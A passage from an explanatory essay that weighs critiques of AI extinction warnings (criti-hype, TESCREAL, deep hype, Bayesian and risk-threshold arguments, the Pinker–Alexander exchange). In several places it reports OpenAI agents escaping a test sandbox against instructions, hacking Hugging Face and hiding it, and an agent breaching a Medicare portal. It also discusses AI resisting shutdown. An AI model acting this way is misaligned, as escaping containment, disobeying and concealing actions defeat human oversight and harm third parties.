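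Step 3 fits some storytellers better than others. The blogger jodi7768, in *The inevitability fetish*, argues that technology billionaires need to call AI inevitable because investors would not otherwise pay for something whose uses nobody has worked out yet. This fairly describes much of what companies say about AI, but Yudkowsky and Soares's call for a treaty assumes that AI is not inevitable.

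### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour quotes that phrase in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), an essay in the socialist magazine Jacobin. According to Horning's *The postman always rings twice*, the term applies to some of technology's fiercest critics, who accept the extravagant claims of developers and executives and so promote the product by accident. For example, when a company boasts that its software can control people's minds, a critic who warns the public about mind control is also advertising the software.

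In this version, the critic is an outsider who makes a mistake, and nobody has to be lying. Other people have since applied the word to insiders. Vice's podcast episode with Vinsel, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, described doom-laden talk about technology as something people tell you "when they're selling something". This description is an accusation about motive, so it needs evidence that the original idea did not need.

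According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel wrote in 2024 that academics who denounce technology's harms often study the latest hyped invention, which few people use yet and which is not the cause of those harms. He advised researchers to begin with people who are suffering. This advice is sound whatever one thinks about extinction, but it would never lead a researcher to a danger that has not hurt anybody yet.

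The main weakness of "criti-hype" as an argument is that using the word means assuming the company's claims are inflated, since repeating a true claim about a product's power isn't hype. Anyone who calls an extinction warning criti-hype therefore has to show separately that AI is less powerful than the warning implies. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna try to do this in *The AI Con* (2025). Leigh Phillips, a science writer who disagrees with them, summarises their case in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), also in Jacobin, as the claim that AI is elaborate autocomplete, which pieces together patterns of words without understanding them and regularly makes things up.

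Phillips responds by pointing to events in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment meant to isolate them. They reached the internet against explicit instructions, worked together to hack the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. This doesn't settle whether such systems understand anything, but it does make "autocomplete" a poor guide to their abilities, which are what an extinction warning depends on.

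### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres offer a history of the people behind the stories. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements:

- **Transhumanism** seeks to overcome human limits, death included, by technology.
- **Extropianism** is an optimistic early branch of transhumanism whose followers expect science to let people live indefinitely.
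- **Singularitarianism** holds that superintelligence is coming and that people should act now to make it turn out well.
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, looks forward to people merging with machines and spreading through the universe.
- **Rationalism** here means the community around LessWrong and similar sites, whose members try to reason with less bias.
- **Effective altruism** is the attempt to find out, by evidence and calculation, how to do the most good.
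- **Longtermism** makes improving the very long-term future a key moral priority.

Gebru and Torres set out the charge in a 2024 paper, which Jaiswal summarises in detail in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025). They divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and tried to improve "human stock" by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation. Transhumanism links the two waves because twentieth-century eugenicists developed it. The best known was the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957.

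They also find first-wave attitudes in the present movements, including a preoccupation with IQ and support for Charles Murray, whose writing on race and intelligence many scholars regard as scientific racism. They think these movements drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a person can, even though many people working on AGI belong to none of them. Billionaires sympathetic to the movements have given them tens of billions of dollars.

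On this view, the utopian and apocalyptic stories are closely linked, and the apocalyptic one is useful to AI companies. A company that says it is protecting humanity from AGI can call itself an AI safety organisation while it releases unsafe products and gathers power. Gebru and Torres also argue, on engineering grounds that don't depend on the history, that nobody can design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. They want developers to build systems with defined purposes instead. *Whose Safety?* (2026) restates the charge against the companies and adds that members of these movements are still trying to build AGI because the threat of apocalypse "animates their quest to develop it first".

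The history of transhumanism is real, but it is weaker evidence for Gebru and Torres's argument than they suggest. Effective altruism, for example, draws at least as much on the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that rich people should give money to famine relief. A movement can also drop its founders' views, so what its members say and fund today is much better evidence than what Huxley believed. The usual argument that AI could cause human extinction relies on a machine being able to plan and act more effectively than people, not on the concept of IQ.

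The bundle also includes people who are trying to defeat one another. Andreessen's Twitter profile for a while included the word "TESCREAList", as Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* records, but in his manifesto he treats worries like Yudkowsky's as the enemy's ideas. Torres wrote that effective altruists and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, have "more or less identical" visions of the future, a remark quoted on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page. That is largely true of the distant future, which both camps picture as a universe full of flourishing minds. But they disagree about whether AI companies should be allowed to carry on, which is the question that most directly affects those companies' interests.

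Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It gives some information about who knows whom and who funds what, but it is a poor predictor of what someone wants a legislature to do. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) distinguishes the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it. The TESCREAL criticism applies to one conception, which gives AGI a grand place in human history. A person can reject that conception and still want to know whether AI systems will obey their operators.

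### Deep hype

Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, a sociologist at the Open University of Catalonia, focuses on money. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) contrasts deep hype with ordinary hype, which soon runs out because people adjust their expectations once a company's promised product arrives or fails to. In deep hype, the promise is that civilisation will be transformed at some unspecified time, so nobody can check it now and the excitement can last for decades.

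He finds nine kinds of uncertainty that keep it going. Four concern AGI itself: what the term means, what the system would be for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, rivalry between countries, human survival and ethics. Promoters fill these gaps with what he calls sociotechnical fictions, imagined futures that readers don't recognise as fiction because they appear in technical papers, company plans and testimony. A vague promise suits investors because each can picture a different market. Their money pays for research, and visible progress makes the larger promise more believable, which attracts more money.

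Fear is also part of this cycle. Belsunces Gonçalves borrows the phrase "wishful worries" for imagined threats that overshadow urgent problems, and thinks such worries let technology leaders pose as ethical guardians of the future. His clearest example is Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, which offers an identity and payment system for a world full of AI. On this view, Altman is selling a remedy for problems that his other company is helping to create.

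Some of the financial evidence is striking:

| What happened | What it supports |
|---|---|
| In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, at a valuation of $300 billion, explicitly to pursue AGI | The promise attracts money |
| OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to count AGI as achieved once it could generate $100 billion in profit | The partners treated AGI partly as a commercial target |
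| Altman warned senators about AGI's dangers, told an interviewer that life would go on mostly the same way, and assured investors of returns | He stresses different things to different audiences |

None of this isolates the effect of the warnings. An investor can expect AGI to earn $100 billion without thinking it might kill everyone, and would presumably prefer that it carried no such risk. *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026) observes that Anthropic regularly warns about AI and then takes in tens of billions of dollars, but the company also sells a product that many customers want. To show that the warnings helped, researchers would have to compare Anthropic with a similar company that didn't make them. Evidence that they were a sales technique could be an investor pitch or an internal memo in which executives chose to emphasise extinction because it sells. Belsunces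 Gonçalves works mainly from public statements, which rarely show why executives made them.

Lobbying provides better evidence of what companies want. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3, a language model then on sale, was not in itself a high-risk system. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. The two positions are compatible, since the future systems that worried him would be far more capable. But a company that accepts rules for hypothetical products and resists them for current ones is acting roughly as the fifth step describes.

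The theory of deep hype has problems of its own. Belsunces Gonçalves describes the main figures as cyberlibertarians, people who reject democratic regulation of technology. He includes Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prizewinning pioneer of AI, but none of them fits that description. His claim that AGI is "not technically feasible" is surprisingly confident for a paper about uncertainty, and AI systems have improved a great deal since he made it. He also overstates how hard the promises are to check. Some forecasters do avoid scrutiny by giving vague dates, but *AI 2027* gave figures, and its forecasters later graded them.

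He also misdates an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, placing it six days after Altman's Senate appearance in May 2023, as though the two belonged to one campaign. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Elon Musk has funded, published the letter in March, asking companies to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Altman did not sign it.

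### Three essays from the autumn of 2026

The sales-pitch argument reached a large audience in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Seymour, Natasha Lennard and Philip Ball all rejected the alarm but relied on motive to very different degrees.

Seymour is the bluntest. Phillips reports that on the social network X he called the risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public-relations game. In his more careful Jacobin essay, Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, mean what they say. He asks why people would keep building something they think has a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction, and answers that "the risk is the justification". The reasoning he describes is that if conscientious people don't build it, worse people will. He notes that such fears were part of the reason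 for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had bought.

Fear of AI helped to start companies that now compete to build it, whether or not their founders were sincere. This is the best-supported part of the case. It also undermines the title of Seymour's essay, because someone who believes a warning enough to reorganise a career around it isn't giving a sales pitch in the usual sense.

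Seymour separately argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. He thinks the warnings first use "goal" as a convenient description of what a system regularly does, then treat it as an inner cause that could produce further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. If he is right, the warnings fail whether or not anyone profits from them, so his argument should be judged on what it claims about machines.

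Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that whatever executives believe, talk of existential risk is a very convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms such as surveillance and AI in war. This argument is about effects, so it doesn't require her to prove motive, which would be the hardest part. But she then questions motive anyway by calling it a "suspicious time" for Altman, Amodei and Musk to urge a slowdown, with opposition to data centres growing and some classrooms banning AI. She also mentions that AI stocks had fallen during the warnings. That is some evidence against the idea that predicting doom reliably attracts investors, though a few days of share prices can't show how the warnings affect investment over several years.

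Branko Marcetic argues in *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), also in Jacobin, that overstating what AI can do has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready, and makes newcomers more likely to trust its mistakes. This is a more specific charge than distraction. It applies most obviously to the utopian promise, since a warning that AI might exterminate humanity is unlikely to persuade a hospital to buy it.

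In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball criticizes how the debate is framed. He thinks journalists assume that the people who make a technology know best what it will do, and that the industry has exploited this assumption by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand. The myth flatters these men even when it makes them frightening, because it implies that only a genius could make something so dangerous. Ball suspects that they now believe it themselves. If technical progress is also treated as a law of nature, the public has nothing left to decide.

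Ball's complaint about expertise is a good one, because knowing how to train a language model doesn't make someone an authority on biological weapons or on how governments behave in a crisis. But his subheading describes extinction as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself", and his own examples include Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking, a physicist with no AI company. Wiener and Good had published their warnings half a century earlier. The industry adopted this story and has helped to spread it, but did not invent it.

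Some of the firmest replies to the sales-pitch argument came from the left, where it is most popular. These writers treat distrust of the companies as a reason to take the danger more seriously. Phillips concedes that earlier hype about cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and earlier panics about nanotechnology and particle colliders, give people good reason to be sceptical, but he points out that there is a wolf in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), Futrelle tells readers of The Nation to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation. In *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Garrison Lovely accepts that AI poses existential risks and concludes that managing them means taking on the industry's concentrated power.

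### Who gains from a warning

Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls the companies' behaviour "doom trolling". He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might start bursting into flames and that it can do nothing about this as long as less cautious carmakers exist. Everyone would find the announcement absurd. Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don't) Know It*, asks why, if extinction is close, the companies don't shut their systems down.

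The usual answer, which Newport mocks, is that a rival would carry on. That answer suits the companies, but it may also be true. A fairer test is whether a company supports binding limits on everybody, itself included. The record so far is mixed. In 2024, OpenAI and Andreessen's firm opposed a California bill that would have made the largest developers guard against catastrophes. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. If warnings of extinction were simply good for business, companies should welcome the laws that follow from them.

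A critic can reply that regulation sometimes protects the largest companies, because they can afford lawyers and safety teams that a small competitor can't. That may explain support for licensing, but it doesn't explain the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, because a company can't protect its market by having its product banned. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced research until the United States had new safety rules.

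Many of the people who warn about AI also profit little from doing so. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers. Kokotajlo left OpenAI the next year and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat, and he kept the shares. Warning can bring attention and book sales, and an organisation like MIRI depends on donors who share its fears. But these rewards are small compared with what a senior researcher who stays silent can earn at an AI company.

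A self-serving claim can still be true. Smoke-alarm makers profit from the fear of fire, but fire is a real danger. A speaker's financial interest is a good reason to give their word little weight and to check the claim with someone who doesn't share that interest, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. The same caution applies to reassurance. Belsunces Gonçalves himself recalls how corporations manufactured doubt about the dangers of tobacco and climate change, which they made money by playing down. Andreessen, as an investor in AI, has as large a stake in being believed as Amodei does.

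## The view that the warnings are arguments and should be judged as such

The remaining view is that an extinction warning is an argument, and that readers should ask whether its premises hold, regardless of where it came from or who profits from it. Someone can hold this view without believing the warning. Steven Pinker, for example, insists on attacking ideas rather than people, and in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) he calls most of the scenarios preposterous.

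### The debunking argument

Other critics think the form of the warnings is reason enough to discount them. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. Warnings that AI will kill everyone resemble religious prophecies of the end of the world.
2. Such prophecies have always failed.
3. Therefore the AI warnings deserve little credence.

Thelot gives the clearest recent version of this argument. He finds the six-stage plot in the AI story, compares a superintelligence to the Antichrist because both deceive people by pretending to be good, and concludes that the new apocalypse is "no different than the ones of yesteryears". Others reduce the argument to a label, as Stock (2026) does in *The cult of AI armageddon* when she calls the worriers a cult, though most of her case concerns the motives of effective altruists.

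The first premise is only partly true, because Geraci's parallels mostly concern the hope of a new world, and a warning of extinction contains no such hope. But suppose the resemblance were perfect.

If the critics relied only on the warnings' origins, they would commit the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim false because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail, and chemists have confirmed the structure by other means. Origins do matter when a belief has no other support. If a man expects a crash in March only because of his horoscope, learning this removes any reason to agree with him, but it isn't evidence that there won't be a crash.

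The second premise keeps the argument from being fallacious, because a track record is evidence, and this one is very poor. The American preacher William Miller's followers expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and the broadcaster Harold Camping announced the Rapture for 21 May 2011. Wikipedia lists about 200 such failures. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next prediction will succeed. After *n* failures and no successes, that chance is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), which here is about half of one per cent.

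Laplace's rule assumes that all the attempts are alike. Miller and Camping both calculated their dates from the Bible, so their failures are good evidence against the next person who does that, but much weaker evidence about someone who reasons from how companies train AI systems.

Statisticians call this the problem of the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster chooses to count. No religious prediction of a date for the end of the world has come true. Engineers' warnings about machines they designed have come true far more often. A more pessimistic forecaster could count extinct species, which make up more than 99 per cent of all species that ever lived, or the Neanderthals, who died out after a rival kind of human arrived. None of these classes is obviously the right one for a technology without close precedents, and people tend to choose the class that supports the answer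 they already favour.

A warning can sometimes be judged without a reference class, by checking the mechanism directly. The software developer Maciej Cegłowski opened a sceptical talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), with a worry from 1945 that the first atomic test might set the atmosphere on fire. Although the fear sounds apocalyptic, the physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski noted that they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody understands the goals of AI systems that well, which makes both alarm and reassurance harder to justify.

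Cegłowski added that the physicists had evidently been right, since his audience was sitting in front of him. But if they had been wrong, there would have been no audience. The same bias affects any list of failed predictions of extinction, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. The list would contain only failures whether extinction was unlikely or was likely and people had so far escaped it by luck.

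This survivorship effect means only that the absence of past extinctions is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. It doesn't make any warning more likely to be true, since it applies equally to a crank's forecast of extinction and a scientist's. It also doesn't explain why most of the prophets were wrong, because they predicted events that people would have survived to see, such as the return of Christ or years of tribulation, and those events didn't happen.

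The date in a warning can also be wrong without the argument being wrong, and vice versa. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026). Marcus accepted that AI poses many real risks and defended Coxon against personal smears, but rejected the scenario. He sorted Coxon's statements into those that were true, those that were speculative and those outside Coxon's expertise. Sorting them this way takes more work than calling Coxon a prophet, but it shows readers which statements to doubt.

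### How much the resemblance should count

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Here the evidence is that people tell a religious-sounding story about AI. The numbers that follow are invented to show how the calculation works.

Suppose a reader starts by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger of extinction is real. If it is real, the reader thinks, there is a 0.6 chance that people would tell a religious-sounding story about it. If it isn't, the chance is 0.9, because an imaginary danger has little except a good story to keep it going. The revised probability is:

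(0.10 × 0.6) ÷ (0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.9) = 0.06 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 6.9 per cent

The reader should worry a little less than before. The size of the change depends only on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which here is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. To dismiss the danger, the reader would need a much larger ratio:

| Revised probability, starting from 10 per cent | How many times likelier the story must be if the danger is not real |
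|---|---|
| 6.9 per cent | 1.5 |
| 1 per cent | 11 |
| 0.1 per cent | 111 |
| 1 in 10 million | About 1.1 million |

Even if imaginary dangers always produced such stories, getting down to 0.1 per cent would require real dangers to produce them less than one time in a hundred. That is hard to believe, because people have told such stories about real dangers. Europeans described the Black Death as the end of the world, and people have described nuclear war the same way.

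Someone who starts at 0.1 per cent can dismiss the danger at once, but that conclusion depends on the starting figure, which they then need to defend. The failure of past prophecies can be part of that defence. But a careful reader would count it only once, and not use it both to choose a low starting figure and to lower the figure again.

### The argument in its holders' terms

MIRI's staff set out their case in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). Using "ASI", for artificial superintelligence, they make four claims about the danger:

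1. AI progress does not stop at human level.
2. An ASI would very likely pursue goals.
3. Those goals would very likely be the wrong ones.
4. An ASI with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

They add a fifth, that an aggressive enough policy response can avert the catastrophe. They expect human extinction if researchers build an ASI with anything like present methods.

They support the first claim with evidence from games. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match of the board game Go against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. The fourth claim rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. None of these claims is about prophecy or a fallen world, and a critic can dispute any of them. For instance, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so success at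 it may be a poor guide to how well AI would run an economy or fight a war.

Pinker has also attacked the way the claims fit together. In a comment that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reposted as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people worried about AI lay out a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". The objection is serious because uncertainty accumulates here, as it does in the plot of *AI 2027*. If each of the four claims has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is about 6 per cent. But these figures cover only one route to disaster, and there may be others. For example, terrorists could use an obedient AI to make a pathogen, which wouldn't require the second or third claim to be true.

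### *Nature* and the low bar

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors called the warnings "fearmongering narratives" and contrasted them with serious discussion of actual risks. They also repeated the charge that such talk helps technology firms.

The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The title is his slogan for a rule of risk management that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The burden of proof therefore depends on which mistake would be worse. An emergency department admits many people who turn out not to be having heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free because they most want to avoid convicting the innocent.

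Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, the engineers' own managers overruled them, and the shuttle exploded with seven people on board. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA's engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

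Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, which he puts at about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might kill everyone. By that standard, being 99 per cent sure that AI is safe is far from enough to justify indifference. A 1 per cent chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Price argues that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the warnings with the certainty required, not that the warnings are correct.

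One objection is known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises you an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you trust him, he can always name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. If tiny probabilities of huge losses always matter, the same reasoning could forbid almost anything. Price accepts this but thinks it is irrelevant here, because the people who warn about AI don't give tiny probabilities. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

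Price's answer depends on how accurate those estimates are. Researchers who present papers at AI conferences know how the systems work, but that doesn't make them good at forecasting what societies will do with the systems. The survey question also included outcomes in which people survive. Still, if the typical answer were ten times too high, the corrected figure would be 1 per cent.

The rule is also a better reason to investigate a danger than to take any particular action against it. Investigating takes few resources, whereas halting AI research would be expensive and could delay medicines that save lives. A remedy can also have disastrous side effects, and the same low bar for attention applies to them. Price is right that *Nature*'s editors set that bar much too high, but his slogan is not enough to justify a bill to ban superintelligence.

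### Pinker and Alexander

Pinker criticised the fear of AI in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and has continued to do so. Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate on 20 September 2026. Pinker declined, saying that such debates reward quick retorts and reduce complex questions to yes or no. They exchanged open letters instead, and Pinker followed his with a long essay in November. Some of the exchange was about manners. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable, and Pinker denied ever having insulted him.

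Alexander and Pinker agree about more than their tone suggests. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a satire in Rand's voice, Hollis Robbins observes that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and that neither wants it banned. The last point slightly oversimplifies Alexander's position. Robbins also reports that he expects either adequate alignment research or a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, describes Alexander as a supporter of a global pause who objects to campaigns focused on getting one side to stop alone.

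Pinker thinks the warnings treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals to people to machines, and finally to omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander replied that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He expects progress to level off eventually but sees no reason it should do so just below human ability. He also cited research that found a general factor of ability in animals, meaning that a species good at one mental task tends to be good at others. Similarly, the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets.

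Alexander has the better record on this question. In 2022 he and Pinker argued about whether language models would keep improving as they grew. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who also took part, recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that he and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, and Pinker by its blunders. GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that its successors would get past such failures, while Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 answered the trophy question easily, and a later OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

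These results don't refute Pinker's point about experiments, because mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow. Richard Hanania argued that more intelligence brings diminishing returns, in the article that prompted the emails in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. If he is right, a superintelligence might be less formidable than the word suggests. But to be dangerous, it would only have to be more capable than the people trying to stop it, not omniscient.

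In his introduction to an interview with Pinker, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026), Shermer asks whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. It need not, as Bostrom said in 2014. The argument from instrumental convergence is that a system would seek power as a means to whatever goal it had.

Pinker answers that sensible engineers would never build such a system. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he wrote that nobody would give a machine the single goal of making paperclips regardless of the consequences, since even his food processor has a safety guard. He accused people who spread fear about AI of imagining a technology without obvious safeguards and then announcing that it needs them.

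The most important difference between them may be that Pinker expects safeguards to come with competent engineering, whereas Alexander thinks training can give a machine goals its builders never intended. A food processor's guard works because its designers know exactly where the blade is. Recent events support Alexander on the narrow question of whether safeguards work. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face despite explicit instructions not to go online.

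But a failed safeguard isn't an attempt to take over the world. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) cites another breach, in which an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal, as proof that the real danger is mundane. He thinks the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes that danger worse. Alexander's and Korman's readings both fit the facts so far. Companies can't yet make their agents obey reliably, and the damage has been of a kind that security engineers know how to deal with. Alexander fears that the same failure in a much more capable system would be unrecoverable.

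**Dependence on people.** According to Robbins, Pinker also takes comfort in AI's reliance on chips and electricity that people produce, while Alexander believes people will hand that control to machines. Pinker is describing the present and Alexander is predicting a change, so they could both be right. In *AI 2027*, the AI waits until robots can run the factories before it kills anyone, so the spread of capable robots is an obvious thing to watch.

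Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Robbins quotes Pinker as calling such figures "moods with decimal points". Pinker has a point. Geoffrey Hinton has given the risk as 10 per cent within 20 years and, in a 2024 question-and-answer session, as more than 50 per cent, and there are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a better number. But anyone deciding whether to regulate has to act on some view of the odds, and stating that view without a number doesn't make it more reliable. Someone who calls the danger "preposterous" is also estimating its probability, and doing so with great confidence.

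Pinker also complains that constant warnings of doom make people fatalistic. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes his evidence, a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked so grim that they should focus on themselves and those they loved. A survey like this can't show whether the warnings caused the attitude. Even if they did, that would be a reason to deliver warnings carefully and wouldn't show that the danger is unreal.

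### Why informed people disagree

Pinker and Alexander seem to want much the same future, and this is typical. In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong analysed long interviews from Lex Fridman's popular podcast, which often features scientists and technologists. They used several language models to break each guest's reasoning into premises and sort these into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find where their premises contradicted each other.

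The podcast guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, the two contradicted each other in 82 per cent of pairs. The share was much lower for arguments about AI's effects on jobs (37 per cent) and on human relationships (26 per cent), where people with opposite attitudes were often talking about different things. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and seldom about current facts. Values and definitions mattered more in the debate about AI companions, where people disagree about what counts as a genuine relationship.

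Yann LeCun is a pioneer of AI and a leading optimist about it. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. They agree about what AI can do now, and both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy argues that safety would require extremely complex software to run without a bug for a century or more, and that extinction would leave no second chance. Neither position depends on religious prophecy, and both can be examined as arguments. People could test now, at least on a small scale, whether AI assistants can block manipulation. They could also ask Yampolskiy whether safety really requires perfection, since a bug in an aeroplane's software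 doesn't usually make it crash.

The method is limited because Fridman's guests aren't a random sample of experts, and because the language models had to infer at least one unstated premise for about three-quarters of the conclusions. Two human coders checked the results for 30 speakers. An earlier project brought opposing experts together for months of structured discussion and reached a similar diagnosis of the disagreement. The experts' views still converged very little, which suggests that knowing exactly where two people disagree does little to change their minds.

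### A forecast with neither ending

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the promise and the warning share a mistake. They published their essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that it will change the economy over decades. They still consider it important, and put it in the same category as electricity and the internet.

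Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast on separating three things: inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting those products adopted across society. Adoption is slow for reasons that better models don't remove. Factory owners gained little from electricity for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work around it. Hospitals and banks have to be careful because mistakes can do serious harm, and regulators often require them to be. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. They also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings, and think that people can limit AI's power without limiting its intelligence.

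They made some predictions that others can check. For instance, they expected AI to do no meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

AI has since improved very fast, but that alone doesn't refute them. A proof about fluid flow shows that AI can do more, while their claim was about how long the rest of society takes to change. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) distinguishes the direction of change from its speed and scale. People who expect superintelligence soon usually hold three beliefs that each combine the two: that AI will automate AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Williams thinks it would be wrong to dismiss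 the whole outlook as the ramblings of charlatans, but a reader can accept the direction and still doubt the speed.

The events of 2026 do expose two weak points in the case for a slow transition. One is that AI companies don't face the delays that hospitals do. A company can use a new model for AI research as soon as training ends, without waiting for a regulator or a cautious customer. This feedback loop drives the scenario in *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that experiments on AI take time and computing power, much as Amodei said of the time needed for experiments in biology. That reply is reasonable, but judging how much these limits slow the research will require measurements from inside the companies rather than an analogy with electric motors.

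The other weak point is that slow adoption protects people only from systems that can't do harm until they are adopted. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company were still in testing, and no business had reorganised itself around them. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably treat the break-in as a security problem and call for stronger defences, which is sensible advice whichever forecast is right.

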